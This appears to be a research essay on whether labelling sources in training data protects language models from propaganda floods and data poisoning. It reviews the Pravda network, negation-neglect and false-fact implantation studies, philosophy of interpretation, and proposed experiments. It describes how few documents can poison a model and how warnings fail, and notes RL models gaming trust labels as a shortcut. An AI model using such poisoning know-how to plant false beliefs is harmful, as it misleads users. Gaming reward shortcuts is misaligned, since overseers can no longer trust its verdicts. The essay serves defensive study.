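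Almost all of the citations came in response to very specific questions that few reliable outlets had covered. The researchers blame these "data voids" rather than deliberate manipulation, but both could be involved, since someone who wants to plant a falsehood has good reason to choose a subject that nobody else writes about. The study is also small, and it tested chatbots that could search the web, so its results reveal little about what the chatbots had learned in training. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported on a new case in July 2026 in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

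Developers can block a site from search results, but it is much harder to remove its influence from a trained network. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, but it could be a large share of the pages on an obscure topic.

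DFRLab also tested whether a large open-weight model from Meta would reproduce a 2023 article when given its opening. The article, by the Russian state outlet RT, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model reproduced it almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Publishing many pages evidently isn't enough to make a model reproduce them, perhaps because Meta filters its training data. The model was too old to have been trained on most of Pravda's output, so DFRLab couldn't test whether it would reproduce that.

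Reciting an article doesn't show that a model treats it as true, since a model that had learned only that RT published those words could also recite them. It would be more worrying if the text changed what a model says when asked directly about the laboratories. An attacker may not need much text to change a model's behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred malicious documents can be enough to compromise even a large model.

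### Would a flood of flat-Earth pages teach only about their writers?

Fornasiere and colleagues consider an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They say that an ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, and that every extra copy would make the problem worse. If the training data instead recorded who said what, they say, each copy would serve "only to sharpen the trained model's understanding of the people who claim so" and would not necessarily make the model more likely to agree.

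By Bayes' rule, "only" is correct if the pages are equally probable whether the Earth is round or flat. Otherwise each page is also evidence about the Earth, and small amounts of evidence add up. Suppose a network treats the pages as independent and gives each a likelihood ratio of just 1.001 in favour of a flat Earth. A million pages would then multiply the odds by a number with more than 430 digits, which would outweigh any realistic set of measurements. In LawZero's design, the Explainer must propose the truth of a claim as one explanation of every record that asserts it, so the pages affect the Predictor's estimate for the claim itself.

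An ideal reasoner would avoid this mistake, because a million near-identical pages are much easier to explain by a campaign than by a million separate observers. As in the example of the twenty sources, it would count the pages as roughly one report, or as none if the campaign would have published them whether or not they were true. So the prediction by Fornasiere and colleagues is nearly right for the ideal posterior if the prior allows for campaigns and the pages show signs of a common origin. Labelling the sources makes this inference possible, but the network still has to make it. If 150 sites republish the same article, the records may list 150 sources, and the label "this site said X" doesn't show that they share an origin. Dates and near-identical wording would help, but a campaign can use a language model to reword every copy.

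The flat Earth is also an easy example, because a great many measurements contradict it. Few measurements or other writers are available to contradict a false claim about what a particular laboratory does. A flood of such claims could make up most of the evidence on the subject, and it would be harder to tell from honest reporting.

Bengio and colleagues are more modest in the July 2026 paper. They expect only partial protection, because attacks on the training data as a whole or on the labelling software could still succeed. Their formal argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the finished system's behaviour. They think such an attack would be difficult, especially with labelled sources, but they don't analyse it. The Pravda network suggests that people are already trying something similar, though with little success so far.

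### An experiment that would measure the protection

Researchers could test how much protection remains by flooding a small, invented world with false reports. They would write a program that generates facts, measurements, and people who report on them with known habits and errors. They would then know every true answer, and if the world were simple enough, they could also calculate the exact posterior.

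They would then train networks of the same size from scratch on three versions of the resulting text: the plain text, the text with its sources labelled, and the labelled text with LawZero's full training objective. Comparing the three would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the objective. Into each version they would insert a false claim 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times, in four ways:

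- as exact copies
- as reworded copies from apparently unrelated sources
- as statements by imitators who are accurate about everything else
- as honest reports by people who made separate mistakes

They would repeat all of this with and without measurements that bear on the claim. After training, they would ask each network whether the claim is true and, separately, whether particular sources had made it. Bengio and colleagues already suggest comparing answers to these two kinds of question, though not when a flood of sources makes the same claim.

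If LawZero is right, the network trained with the full method should become more confident about who said what as the copies multiply, while its probability for the claim itself soon levels off. If that probability keeps climbing with the number of copies, the labels have not solved the problem. The honest reports are a control. Independent agreement among people who checked for themselves should raise the network's probability for the claim. A network that ignored all testimony would not be misled by copies, but it would also fail to learn from these reports.

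Tests with imitators need a different standard, because even the exact posterior will be wrong where the imitators' records look just like honest ones. No training method should be expected to do better than that posterior, so the gap between it and the network would measure the weakness of the method. The posterior's own distance from the truth would measure the damage done by the attack. Researchers could then corrupt a small share of the labels, for instance by filing some of the false claims as measurements, to see how quickly the protection disappears when the attack reaches the labelling software.

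## Whether a speaker's beliefs and meanings can be told apart

Methods for weighing sources, spotting copiers and allowing for motives all assume that the listener knows what the words mean. Philosophers have long asked what happens without that assumption. Suppose two friends see a ketch sail by, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have a small second mast near the stern, which stands in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast is, in which case he has a false belief. Or he may have seen the boat correctly but use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, in which case he said something true.

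In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson points out that if we know only that a speaker holds a sentence true, we know neither what the speaker means by it nor what they believe. The speaker's acceptance of the sentence is "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief, and many combinations of the two would produce it.

Seeing more boats would help only up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener starts out 90% confident that her friend uses "yawl" normally and mistakes one ketch in ten for a yawl. She gives 5% to his using the word differently, and 5% to his having a consistent mistaken belief, such as a wrong idea of where the rudder post is on boats like this. Under either of the last two explanations, he calls every ketch a yawl. After he has done so three times in a row, the chance that he makes only occasional slips falls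 to about 1%, and the other two explanations rise to nearly 50% each. Those two stay equally likely however many more boats go by, because he would say the same words in either case.

She could ask him where the mast stands. But if he answers "behind the rudder post", he may believe the mast stands there, or he may use "rudder post" differently too.

### Quine's rabbit

The modern debate began with W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local person says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when people agree. The linguist even has to guess the words for "yes" and "no", for instance by repeating people's remarks back to them and seeing which word they answer with.

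Suppose the guess passes every test, so that people agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". The word could still apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a stage of its life and some of its parts, so all three translations fit people's answers equally well. A linguist who settles on whole rabbits assumes that the speakers, like us, have a short word for them.

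Quine made the same claim about whole languages. He held that one could reshuffle all of a person's sentences, pairing each with another that is not equivalent in any plausible sense, without changing anything the person is disposed to say. Two complete translation manuals could then fit all possible behaviour and still disagree, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of translation.

Quine's indeterminacy of translation goes further than an ordinary failure of identifiability. If a logbook's entries can't show whether a spring is dry or running, there is still a fact about which it is. Quine thought that once two translation manuals fit everything people are disposed to say, there is no further fact about which manual is right.

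### Davidson's method

Davidson took up the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). His interpreter looks for a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true, rather than a translation manual. For example, "Il neige" is true if and only if it is snowing. The theory must derive these conditions from a limited stock of rules about words, because a speaker can understand an unlimited number of new sentences.

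The interpreter begins by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that she can do this without knowing what the sentences mean. She then assigns each sentence truth conditions that she believes are met when the speaker holds it true. If he accepts "Il neige" almost only when she can see snow falling, she takes the sentence to be about snow.

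This assumption that the speaker is mostly right is the principle of charity. Without it, the interpreter can't get started, because she needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what he means, and what he means to work out what he believes. With it, she can provisionally treat his beliefs as known, work out his meanings, and then use those to find where he disagrees with her. Davidson allows for mistakes that are easy to explain, so a man who calls a ketch a "yawl" may simply be wrong if he glimpsed it from far away through fog. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word differently.

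Davidson holds that interpretation requires charity. A person can be wrong about a yawl only if he has many true beliefs about boats, masts and water, because without them his belief wouldn't be about yawls. But Davidson also accepts that charity leaves some cases open. When other people think differently from us, he writes, no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts.

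### Lewis's Karl

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, a reply to Davidson, gave the interpreter much more to work with. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and the state of every particle in him, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis was not proposing a practical method. He wanted to know which constraints a correct answer must satisfy, and he suggested six:

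| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, by our standards |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He follows a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
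| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or ours |

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from the evidence Karl has had and from everything he does, including talking. Only then would he ask what Karl's words mean. This order helps with the ketch, because if the speaker builds an accurate model of the passing boat and puts the mast in front of the rudder post, he evidently saw it correctly, so he must mean something different by his word.

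Other speakers can help too. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since Karl is not the only being of his kind. If everyone at the speaker's sailing club calls ketches yawls, the speaker is more likely to be following local usage than making a personal mistake, although the members might all have learned about rudder posts from the same inaccurate handbook.

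Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. The meanings of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of their parts, and when no interpretation satisfies every principle, there may be several equally good compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what someone believes. He wrote that if anyone proved the known constraints allowed this, it would show that some constraints were still missing. He labelled this view a "Credo", and it is more a commitment than an argument.

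### The permutation argument

Quine's rabbit leaves some doubt about what a word refers to. The permutation argument, which Williams (2012) sets out in *Davidson on reference*, makes the doubt as large as possible. Take a language with the names "Asa" and "Beth" and the verb "runs", and swap the two women:

| | Ordinary scheme | Swapped scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Asa" refers to | Asa | Beth |
| "Beth" refers to | Beth | Asa |
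| "Runs" applies to Asa if | Asa runs | Beth runs |
| "Runs" applies to Beth if | Beth runs | Asa runs |
| "Asa runs" is true if | Asa runs | Asa runs |

A change in what predicates apply to can cancel a change in what names refer to. Let *f* be any one-to-one mapping of everything there is onto everything there is. If a name used to refer to *n*, let it now refer to *f*(*n*), and if a predicate used to apply to *x*, let it now apply to *f*(*x*). The sentence "*n* is *F*" used to be true when *n* was among the things that are *F*. It is now true when *f*(*n*) is among the images of those things. Because *f* is one-to-one, these two conditions hold in exactly the same circumstances. "Somebody runs" also keeps its truth value.

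Williams introduces the idea by having "Asa" refer to Asa's best friend and "runs" apply to the best friends of people who run. That version fails if two people share a best friend. If Beth is the best friend of both Asa and Carl, "Asa runs" comes out true when only Carl runs. The general argument avoids this by requiring a one-to-one mapping.

On this argument, "Aristotle" could refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri without changing the truth of any sentence. Davidson accepted this conclusion. He regarded reference as a theoretical device for getting the truth conditions of sentences right, so he thought there was no fact of the matter about which scheme of reference is correct.

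This is not a serious problem for someone who only wants to learn what is true from what people say, because a truthful report of "Asa runs" means that Asa runs under either scheme. The two readings of "yawl" are a bigger problem because they differ on what the speaker claimed.

### Causes and natural properties

An obvious reply is that "Asa" refers to Asa because she causes people to use the name. As Williams explains, Davidson doubted that anyone could turn this into a full theory of reference. Such a theory is hard to give even for names of ordinary objects, and a complete one would also have to cover numbers, unobservable particles and words such as "not". Causes rule out the creature on Alpha Centauri, at least for words people learn by seeing things, but they don't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, since light that bounces off one also bounces off the other.

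Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a widespread view that a theory of mental content needs to include both the causes and the effects of mental states. A state's correlations are a good guide to its content in perception, but a worse one for concepts such as addition or democracy. For those concepts, the state's effects on later thought and behaviour are a better guide, though they often leave several answers open. In the ketch example, causes alone are not enough to choose between the two readings, because a ketch prompted the remark on both. The speaker's eyesight and his later actions are better evidence.

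Lewis replied to permutations, in papers from 1983 and 1984, that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what words mean. Running is a more natural property than being paired by *f* with someone who runs. This excludes most of the strange schemes, but it assumes a ranking of properties that nobody can infer from what speakers do. It also doesn't settle the boat example, because having a mast in front of the rudder post is no more natural than having one behind it.

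A learning system could imitate Lewis's preference with a prior that favours short descriptions, as LawZero's design does. The description of a permuted scheme has to include the mapping as well as everything in the ordinary scheme, so it will usually be longer. How much longer depends on the language used for the descriptions.

### Charity when most people are wrong

The principle of charity assumes that speakers are mostly right, which sounds like a bad assumption for finding out where they are wrong. For example, Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. A very charitable interpreter could make his sentence true by taking "revolves around" to mean "crosses the sky as seen from", but that would hide a real mistake.

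Lewis noticed this problem with the crude principle of charity, which gives Karl our own beliefs wherever possible. His improved version gives Karl the beliefs we would have had in his place, including the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Lewis required that some single method of reasoning lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Philosophers often call a rule of this kind the principle of humanity, a name Richard Grandy introduced in 1973. This rule works for Ptolemy, because someone with only his observations might well have agreed with him.

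Even a crude principle of charity allows a majority to be wrong about a particular question. People who believe that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis also have thousands of true beliefs about hands, joints and pain. These are enough to fix what "arthritis" means, so an interpreter has no reason to redefine the word to make the myth true. Charity is a bigger problem when the mistake runs through a whole theory. Nineteenth-century physicists wrote a great deal about the "luminiferous aether", which does not exist. An interpreter following the principle of charity would tend to read "aether" as their word for the electromagnetic field, which makes many of their sentences true. An interpreter following the principle of humanity can say that they had good evidence that light travels in waves and wrongly inferred a substance for the waves to travel through.

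The principle of humanity has its own difficulties. The interpreter must know what evidence the speakers had and how people reason from such evidence. Records of source and date would supply some of this, but rarely all of it. She also judges by her own beliefs. Lewis saw no alternative and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair answer for a person, but a model that learned its opinions from what the majority wrote would judge the majority right, unless it also had independent evidence such as measurements.

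### Preferences and irrationality

A very similar problem arises when an observer tries to work out what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. A reward function *R* says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns that reward function into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes included. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π, which says what she does in every situation:

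*p*(*R*) = π

Imagine a woman who loses at chess to her daughter every Sunday. All of these pairs fit her moves:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | She pursues her goal but makes certain typical mistakes |
| To lose | She pursues the opposite of her goal, with the same mistakes |
| To make exactly these moves | She chooses perfectly |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |

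Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner like the one in the last row produces the same behaviour from every reward function. Watching more games would not help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the woman would do in every possible situation. If a machine tries to serve her without further assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

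One might hope that the true explanation is also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. For any planner *p*, they define −*p* as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The reversed pair, in the second row of the table, therefore fits just as well, and its description is only a few symbols longer or shorter. The last two pairs can be shorter than either, because a programmer can build them from the policy with a few extra instructions. The true pair also has to describe the woman's biases in detail. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

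These results vary in strength. The argument that the true pair is complicated is mostly qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. All the comparisons depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Pairs of comparable length can also differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a reversed pair ten bits longer than the true one would be about a thousand times less probable. Simplicity might therefore rule out the reversed pair in a suitable language, but it would still favour the pairs in the last two rows if the biases take many bits to describe.

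Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone can't supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Charity has the same job in Davidson's method, and the methods for weighing sources depend on something similar:

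| Observed | Unknown | Assumption that separates the unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences a person holds true | Beliefs and meanings | Charity or humanity |
| Actions | Preferences and irrationality | Normative assumptions |
| Conflicting claims | Truth and source reliability | Most sources do better than chance |

Whenever we infer a speaker's beliefs and meanings from what he says, the opposite beliefs and meanings fit equally well. If Karl meant the opposite of what we think by every sentence, and also believed the opposite, he would say all the same things. The principle of charity rules this out because Karl would then have to believe the weather was dry whenever rain was falling on him.

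The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside a person might tell us more. If the chess player's brain compares possible moves before she chooses one, that counts against the last row of the table. Lewis allowed his interpreter such evidence about Karl, but nobody has evidence nearly as detailed as he imagined.

### Interpreting language models

Researchers have nearly complete access to the inside of an artificial network, so Chalmers describes a third version of the problem. Davidson started from behaviour and Lewis from physical facts. AI researchers can start from a network's weights, activations, inputs and outputs, together with facts about its surroundings, and work out its beliefs and goals. Chalmers prefers broad terms for these states, so that the project does not depend on whether AI systems have minds. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of everything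 important that a system judges to be true or is trying to achieve.

An experiment that Chalmers discusses raises the question about the yawl again. Researchers altered a language model called GPT-J so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the researchers had changed something like a belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that they had changed what follows a certain phrase rather than what the model represents about the tower.

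The evidence is better for a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found activity in the network that matched the position of the pieces. When they changed this activity to show a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, so the activity also affects its moves.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a language model believes. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Language models also did little except produce text at the time. Models that work as agents now provide much more behaviour to study, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) argues that research on what models represent needs behavioural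 evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for an internal state that might count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model should have learned, consistent across related sentences, the same for every subject, and used by the model in producing its output. They connect accuracy with the principle of charity. Someone learning an unknown language would start with remarks about chairs and rain, not monetary policy, and researchers should likewise start with settled facts. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which they note is closer to Lewis's version of charity, but rejected this because it is much harder to check.

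A drawback of charity about settled facts is that other properties coincide with truth for those facts. Herrmann and Levinstein list being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by scientists. Even small gaps in the test sentences can matter. In earlier work, they found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not".

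Finding settled facts that most people reject is much harder than adding negations. Testing whether the model uses a representation might not help either, because a representation of what people generally accept would be useful to a model trained to predict text.

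## Whether a trained network respects the label "someone said"

LawZero's plan needs a network that can train on "the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated that the Earth is accelerating upward" and learn about the society without treating the claim as true. But training adjusts a network in small steps to make its training text more probable. A record of what someone said usually contains the claim word for word, so those adjustments might make the claim more probable everywhere, whatever its label.

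### Training on claims marked as false

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They then continued training a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for each claim.

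They asked each copy 50 questions about its claim and measured the share of answers that treated the claim as true. They call this share the belief rate, so "belief" here refers to how a model answers.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No new documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true story | 39.9% |
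| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the rise in belief. Belief stayed about as high even when sentences before and after every mention of the claim repeated that it was false. Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model. A failure to understand the warnings does not explain the result, because the model mostly rejected the claims when it had the same documents in its context (last row of the table).

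The wording of the denial made a large difference. Models largely learned denials correctly when the denial was inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." The 7% in the table is the belief rate for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist. The model had read many times that he is not a dentist and had learned to associate his name with dentistry, which showed up when it had to fill in a missing word. When the researchers stopped training it to predict words about dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

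Mayne and colleagues also tried four other kinds of qualifier on the smaller Qwen model, including labels that called the claim fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true. Belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case. This result matters more to LawZero than the one about denials, because "someone said" is also a qualifier that leaves the claim's wording intact, even though LawZero's records keep the attribution close to the claim.

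### Two models that fit the text equally well

A further experiment suggests why the warnings fail. Mayne and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on documents that said Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and repeatedly warned that this was false. They also included answers to 150 questions about the claim, and no answer treated it as true. The resulting model denied the eruption when asked, and it predicted unseen documents as well as a model trained without the answers, with an average penalty of 1.12 for both. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate quickly rose.

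A model that accepted the claim and one that rejected it therefore fitted the text equally well, so next-token prediction favored neither. This is another failure of identifiability, and training still moved the model toward accepting the claim. Mayne and colleagues describe this as a bias toward representing claims as true, and leave its origin to future work.

In a short experiment left out of the paper, each document came after a paragraph describing the claim, which the model read but was not trained to predict. The model still trained on the whole document, yet its belief in the claim did not rise at all. Perhaps the model could use the paragraph to predict the document, so training did little to store the claim in its parameters.

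### Disclaimers, pretence and famous names

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already tested disclaimers in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents supporting false facts of varying plausibility, and added a line to each document stating that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. The disclaimer reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Models asked whether the documents were trustworthy easily spotted the disclaimer.

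Telling the model to pretend worked better. When training conversations began with an instruction to act as if a set of false facts were true, the model did not accept those facts once the instruction was removed. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced the model's belief in the facts but did not eliminate it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual answers.

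Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, to make the sources seem more credible, did not change belief, and neither did removing all names and affiliations. A reasoner that weighed its sources should have learned more from the credible ones. However, belief was already near its maximum on some of the tests, and nothing in the documents showed that famous institutions were right more often than unknown ones.

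These results also count against the view that researchers can read truth out of an ordinary model. Inside the network, the more plausible false facts came to resemble true statements, so a linear probe would tend to score them as true. Only falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge remained easy to distinguish from true statements.

Yet language models do not treat everything in their training text as true. They treat Harry Potter as a character in a book, probably in part because many documents describe him that way. Mayne and colleagues found informally that when half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence, belief in the more far-fetched claims ended near zero. Plain denials elsewhere in the training text may therefore correct much of what models would otherwise absorb, but few documents deny obscure falsehoods.

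Retracted scientific papers may be a real example, since the text often stays unchanged below a retraction notice. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the paper's subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This is weak evidence, because the model may also have trained on copies from before the retraction.

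### Learning which label to trust

In the experiments with warnings, the model could predict the training text equally well whether or not it applied the label to the claim. But networks do learn from a label when it helps them predict something else, as Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

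In the experiment, random strings replaced the names of famous people, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training data included definitions linking these aliases to names, and separate questions about them, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other tag never did.

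The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new alias better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to absorb more from one source than from another without being told what the tags meant.

The effect was small but grew with model size. It also appeared weakly in a tiny network trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it doesn't depend on earlier training on ordinary text. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

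LawZero needs more than this, because its network must also store who said what. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted probes to the model's activations as it read questions about an alias, and the probes could not identify which tag had introduced that alias. The model had apparently learned how much to absorb from each source without storing where a particular claim came from. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag in each definition. Word order may therefore affect whether a network stores a claim's source along with the claim.

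### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers can also add source labels to ordinary training text from the start. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, which helped the model learn more from the same amount of data. One proposed explanation is that the model learns to prioritize useful sources. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses.

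Replacing each address with a meaningless code worked equally well, so the model doesn't need to recognise the source's name. The benefit seems to come from marking which documents share a source. This is encouraging for LawZero, because a network could in principle learn the reliability of an unfamiliar source. By contrast, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that labelling documents with quality scores did not speed up training.

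Some of the benefit may have little to do with sources. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a site's name alone, such as en.wikipedia.org, helped less than the full address, which often reveals the topic too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, short descriptions of each document's topic helped almost as much as addresses. These gains are all in general performance. A model could achieve them and still accept false claims from sites it has learned to recognise.

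### Teaching a model to act on a tag

A label's effect can carry over to claims the model has never seen, if training covers enough different claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat anything inside a "facts" tag as true. Each training example had a claim in the tag, usually a false one, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. The model was trained to predict the document but not the tag's contents.

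The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and counted the answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, this share was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. After training, words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared less often when the researchers decoded the network's internal activity. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave them up more easily when challenged than models trained separately on each fact did.

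This training made a model accept labelled claims, which is the reverse of LawZero's purpose. It still suggests that a network can learn a general rule for a label from thousands of varied examples, if the rest of the text depends on the label. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models trained on a single false fact without a tag lost more of it. Attaching each falsehood to a tag may have stopped it from spreading.

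### When a model leans too hard on the label

A network that has learned to use source labels may rely on them too much. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and some evidence, with each source labelled as high or low trust. They then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. The swap changed 4% to 23% of the verdicts that Qwen3 models had been confident in, depending on the model and the test.

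Reinforcement learning made this worse in the larger of the two Qwen3 models. Su and colleagues rewarded it for correct verdicts, proper formatting and citing evidence, with no mention of trust labels. The share of changed verdicts rose from 10.5% to 15.0% on their main test, and also rose on the other five. Results for the smaller model were mixed. In the training data, every claim with a low-trust source was false, so a model could use the labels as a shortcut to the right verdict.

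By Bayes' rule, evidence from a less reliable source should count for less, so the changes from "supported" to "not enough information" may be correct. They account for the whole increase in the larger model. Switches between "supported" and "refuted", which are harder to justify, fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

Training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, reduced the changes by 7% to 35% on four of six tests for the smaller model but had no detectable effect on the larger one. A Predictor could learn a similar shortcut if its sources' reliability varied by subject and it learned only an overall reputation for each source.

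### How much of this applies to the Predictor

Mayne and colleagues' results show that labels alone do not guarantee that a network will separate "S said X" from "X". A network trained to predict words can fit labelled text as well as any other network and still treat X as true. LawZero's design differs from their experiments in two ways that might prevent this.

The Predictor would be trained from the beginning on millions of labelled records, many of them contradicting each other and some bearing on facts that measurements settle. In the experiments, a model that had already learned from unlabelled text was suddenly given heavy warnings about one claim. The work on tags suggests that the variety in the Predictor's records should help. But Mayne and colleagues got mixed or negative results when they tried a small version of this remedy, mixing annotated documents about many claims with documents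 that plainly described the claims as false.

The training target would also differ. The Predictor must give the claim itself a separate probability, and Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the Bayesian posterior minimises. The tie in the Vesuvius experiment could not occur under such an objective, because a network that accepted a claim the posterior rejects would have a higher loss. But in practice training can approach the posterior only indirectly, and its signals may be too weak to overcome a bias toward accepting claims.

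Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn one shared representation for a claim and for the content of reports about it, because the same words express both. This would let testimony inform the network's model of the world, but it might also let mere repetition do so, as seems to happen in *Negation Neglect*.

The findings apply most directly to LawZero's cheaper plan of continuing to train an existing model. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments with such models could provide evidence about the method, even without the guarantees. Success would be impressive because the method would have to overcome an existing bias, but failure would be harder to interpret, since a network trained from scratch might never acquire that bias.

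### An experiment to decide the question

The invented world proposed earlier for testing floods of false reports would also suit this question. Researchers would train four networks on the same labelled text, two from scratch and two starting from an ordinary pretrained model. In each pair, one network would learn to predict words and the other would train with LawZero's objective.

They would then add new claims, each with a 20% chance of being true and each reported by a single source. These are the answers an ideal reasoner would give:

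| Source of the claim | Did the source say it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who is right 90% of the time | Almost certainly | 69% |
| A novelist whose plots ignore the facts | Almost certainly | 20% |
| A propagandist who is right 10% of the time | Almost certainly | 3% |

A network with the bias that Mayne and colleagues found would give a high probability in all three rows of the last column, while one that ignored testimony would give 20% throughout.

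The researchers should repeat each report thousands of times, because Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The right answers stay the same when a source only repeats itself. For some subjects, the training data should include reports but no measurements, as Bengio and colleagues also suggest. This would test whether the network still distinguishes reports from facts on subjects where it has never seen a verified fact. Finally, training should continue for a while on reports alone. The model in the Vesuvius experiment kept the claim and the warning apart only while it had extra help, and a network that did the same would be unsafe to update.

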